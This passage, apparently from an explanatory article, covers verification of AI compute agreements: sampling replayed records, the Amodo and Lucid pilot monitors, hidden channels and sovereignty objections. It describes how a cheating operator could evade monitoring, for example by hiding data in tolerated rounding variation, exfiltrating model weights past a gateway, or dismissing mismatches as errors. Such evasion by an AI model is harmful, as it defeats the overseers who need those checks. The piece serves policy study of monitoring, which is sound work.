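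| Share of false records | 320 checks | 3,200 checks | 32,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 96% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 27% | 96% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 27% | 96% |

The total number of records doesn't appear in the formula, so a data centre ten times as large needs no more checks to detect the same share of false records. The inspectors must choose their sample after the gateway has taken the fingerprints, or the company could make sure that the sampled records were in order.

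The smallest share of false records that inspectors need to detect depends on the rule's computing threshold. If false records accounted for a thousandth of the computing at Abilene, hidden work would take about 46 years to reach 10²⁷ operations but only 17 days to reach 10²⁴. Even over 17 days, a company that falsified one record in a thousand every day would have little chance of escaping detection if inspectors sampled 3,200 records a day.

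### Physical supervision, replay and false alarms

The formula covers only records that exist, and a forbidden training run might produce none. If the company used the resulting model to answer customers, that model's answers would not match the declared model's when the facility repeated the work. Copying the model out of the building would produce traffic the company could not explain. But even a very short result can be valuable, such as the answer to a scientific or military question. Cankaya and colleagues accept that nobody can block every bit of hidden communication, so inspectors would also have to account for how busy the chips were, using taps inside the cluster or other measurements.

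Monitoring also depends on the gateway being the only way in or out. A cheating company would be communicating secretly with its own machines in its own building, so the inspectors would have to rule out extra cables, radio links and disks in people's pockets. Cankaya and colleagues treat this as a separate problem. The closest precedent is the American inspectors' watch outside the missile factory at Votkinsk, which worked because a missile is too large to leave unnoticed. A model fits on a portable disk, so watching the perimeter would not be enough, and inspectors would want people or cameras much closer to the machines. An undeclared data centre would have no gateway at all, and finding it would require satellites, trade records and spies.

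The checks also require the facility to reproduce the company's work exactly, which is difficult because of how computers round numbers. If a machine rounds every result to a whole number, adding 0.4 and 0.4 gives 1, and adding 1,000 to that gives 1,001. But if it starts with 1,000 and adds 0.4 twice, it gets 1,000. AI chips round much more finely, but the order of their additions can vary, and a tiny difference occasionally changes a word in the answer.

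If the facility accepts answers that are approximately right, the company can hide messages in the small variations it tolerates. Cankaya and colleagues consider this by far the largest hidden channel left. They estimate that in the worst case, with 200,000 chips at full load and the company controlling every answer, it could carry a one-terabyte model out of the building in under three days. The remedy is to make the computation repeatable by recording details such as how the company grouped its customers' questions for processing. They cite software that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in April 2026, which is said to make a large commercial model repeatable with little loss of speed. Their proposal doesn't restrict messages hidden in the customers' questions, which people can word however they like.

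Hardware and software errors would also cause false alarms. If they made one honest record in 10,000 fail to match, 3,200 checks a day would produce about two false alarms a week. Two rival governments could not treat each one as a violation, but if they routinely dismissed them, a cheating company could blame its own mismatches on errors. The governments would have to agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch, how much more data the company must reveal at each stage and who makes the final decision. Governments have found such decisions hard even with better evidence, such as the camera recordings from Iraq in 1997.

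### The pilots of 2026

Cankaya and colleagues have so far tested their design only in a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, more than 2,500 times as much. They say dedicated hardware already does each part of the job at full speed. The German stock exchange, for instance, uses dozens of fast programmable taps to record its traffic with precise timestamps. They estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

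Two companies with a commercial interest in the field are working on physical systems. Amodo is building a pilot with network taps on a rack of Nvidia's H200 chips. The pilot would repeat part of the chips' work, using a method called DiFR to compare answers when the repetition is not exact. Amodo is also working on power analysis and ways to wipe a machine's memory.

Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* discusses whether the device should fingerprint whole packets or only their contents. The company must later reproduce exactly the same data, and operators don't usually keep packet headers. If the fingerprint covered the headers, an honest company might be unable to answer a challenge.

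The second company, the startup Lucid Computing, explains its plans in *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*. It is adding monitors to two servers, each with eight H100 chips, at a government-funded research institute. Over 18 months it wants to test claims about where the computing takes place, what it is for and which model is running. One card checks the servers' firmware and signs readings of their power use, and another limits and measures network traffic. A separate computer compares this evidence with a signed list of declared jobs. The institute decides how to attack the system without showing Lucid its plan in advance, and the results will be public even if the attacks succeed.

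This independent testing is the most useful part of the project, since otherwise the company that builds a monitor also judges whether it works. But unlike the gateway, Lucid's system relies partly on security functions inside the processors to report which model is running, so a Chinese laboratory would still have to trust American chips. Lucid aims to estimate computation from power use to within 10 percent, which would be too loose for a limit as strict as 10²⁵ operations. It says that the system is not good enough for a treaty and that nobody has worked out how to scale it to 100,000 chips.

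Lucid also summarises a progress review by Amodo. Methods for checking repeated computations have advanced a good deal, but the review rates the security of the computers that repeat the work, the installation of taps, and physical security and audits as "not on track". Independent attacks on the repeated-computation method had not begun. *Fides*, an open-source test project, goes through the same review item by item and lists software for fully repeatable computation as not started. Neither company appears to have published the results of an attack on a complete system.

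In both pilots, the people running the monitors cooperate with the people whose machines they monitor, as scientists did at the seismic stations near Semipalatinsk in 1986. No pilot has yet placed one government's tap in a rival's data centre.

### What remains of the sovereignty objection

A foreign power could not use the gateway to switch off the chips, the possibility that most alarmed Chinese regulators in the H20 dispute, because the gateway has no connection to the chips' controls and issues no licence that could expire. It works the same way beside a Huawei chip as beside an Nvidia one, so neither country would have to reveal its chip designs or admit inspectors to its chip factories to use it. Each side would build its own half of the monitor, which partly answers Cai Cuihong's complaint about frameworks that the United States alone defines.

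However, the gateway sits in the path of the traffic, so if it failed or somebody sabotaged it, the chips would keep running but customers would lose their connection to them. For a company whose business is answering questions, or a hospital that depends on the answers, this would be much like a shutdown. The owner could reconnect the cables around the gateway within hours, whereas it can't remove a function from a chip. A simple splitter avoids almost all of this danger because it diverts a little light and leaves the rest of the traffic alone, but it can't clean the headers or control the timing.

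Removing the gateway would alert the monitoring side immediately, as removing an IAEA camera does, but more could happen during the gap. A centrifuge workshop needs weeks or months to produce a militarily important number of parts, while a one-terabyte model could leave over a single 100-gigabit link in about 80 seconds. The monitoring side would therefore have to take even short outages seriously, and the monitored side would face accusations every time a power supply failed. Spare gateways would help. So would a rule that automatically cuts all outside connections when a gateway stops, but that rule would give the monitoring side something close to an off-switch for the service.

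Supervising the building may be the most intrusive part of the scheme. Foreign staff or cameras near the machines would reveal information that the fingerprints don't contain, such as the site's layout, its weak points and its engineers' names. The company would also have to keep its customers' conversations for as long as the agreement required, in case a rival government asked to have some of them sent to the checking facility. Even the number of fingerprints per hour could show how busy the service was, unless the company filled quiet periods with dummy traffic.

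Baker and colleagues would limit the intrusion by covering only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, which would exempt universities and small firms. The largest operators, some of which also serve armed forces and intelligence agencies, would still face it. A government could move secret work to separate clusters without gateways, but its rival would then want other assurance that nobody was training a forbidden model there.
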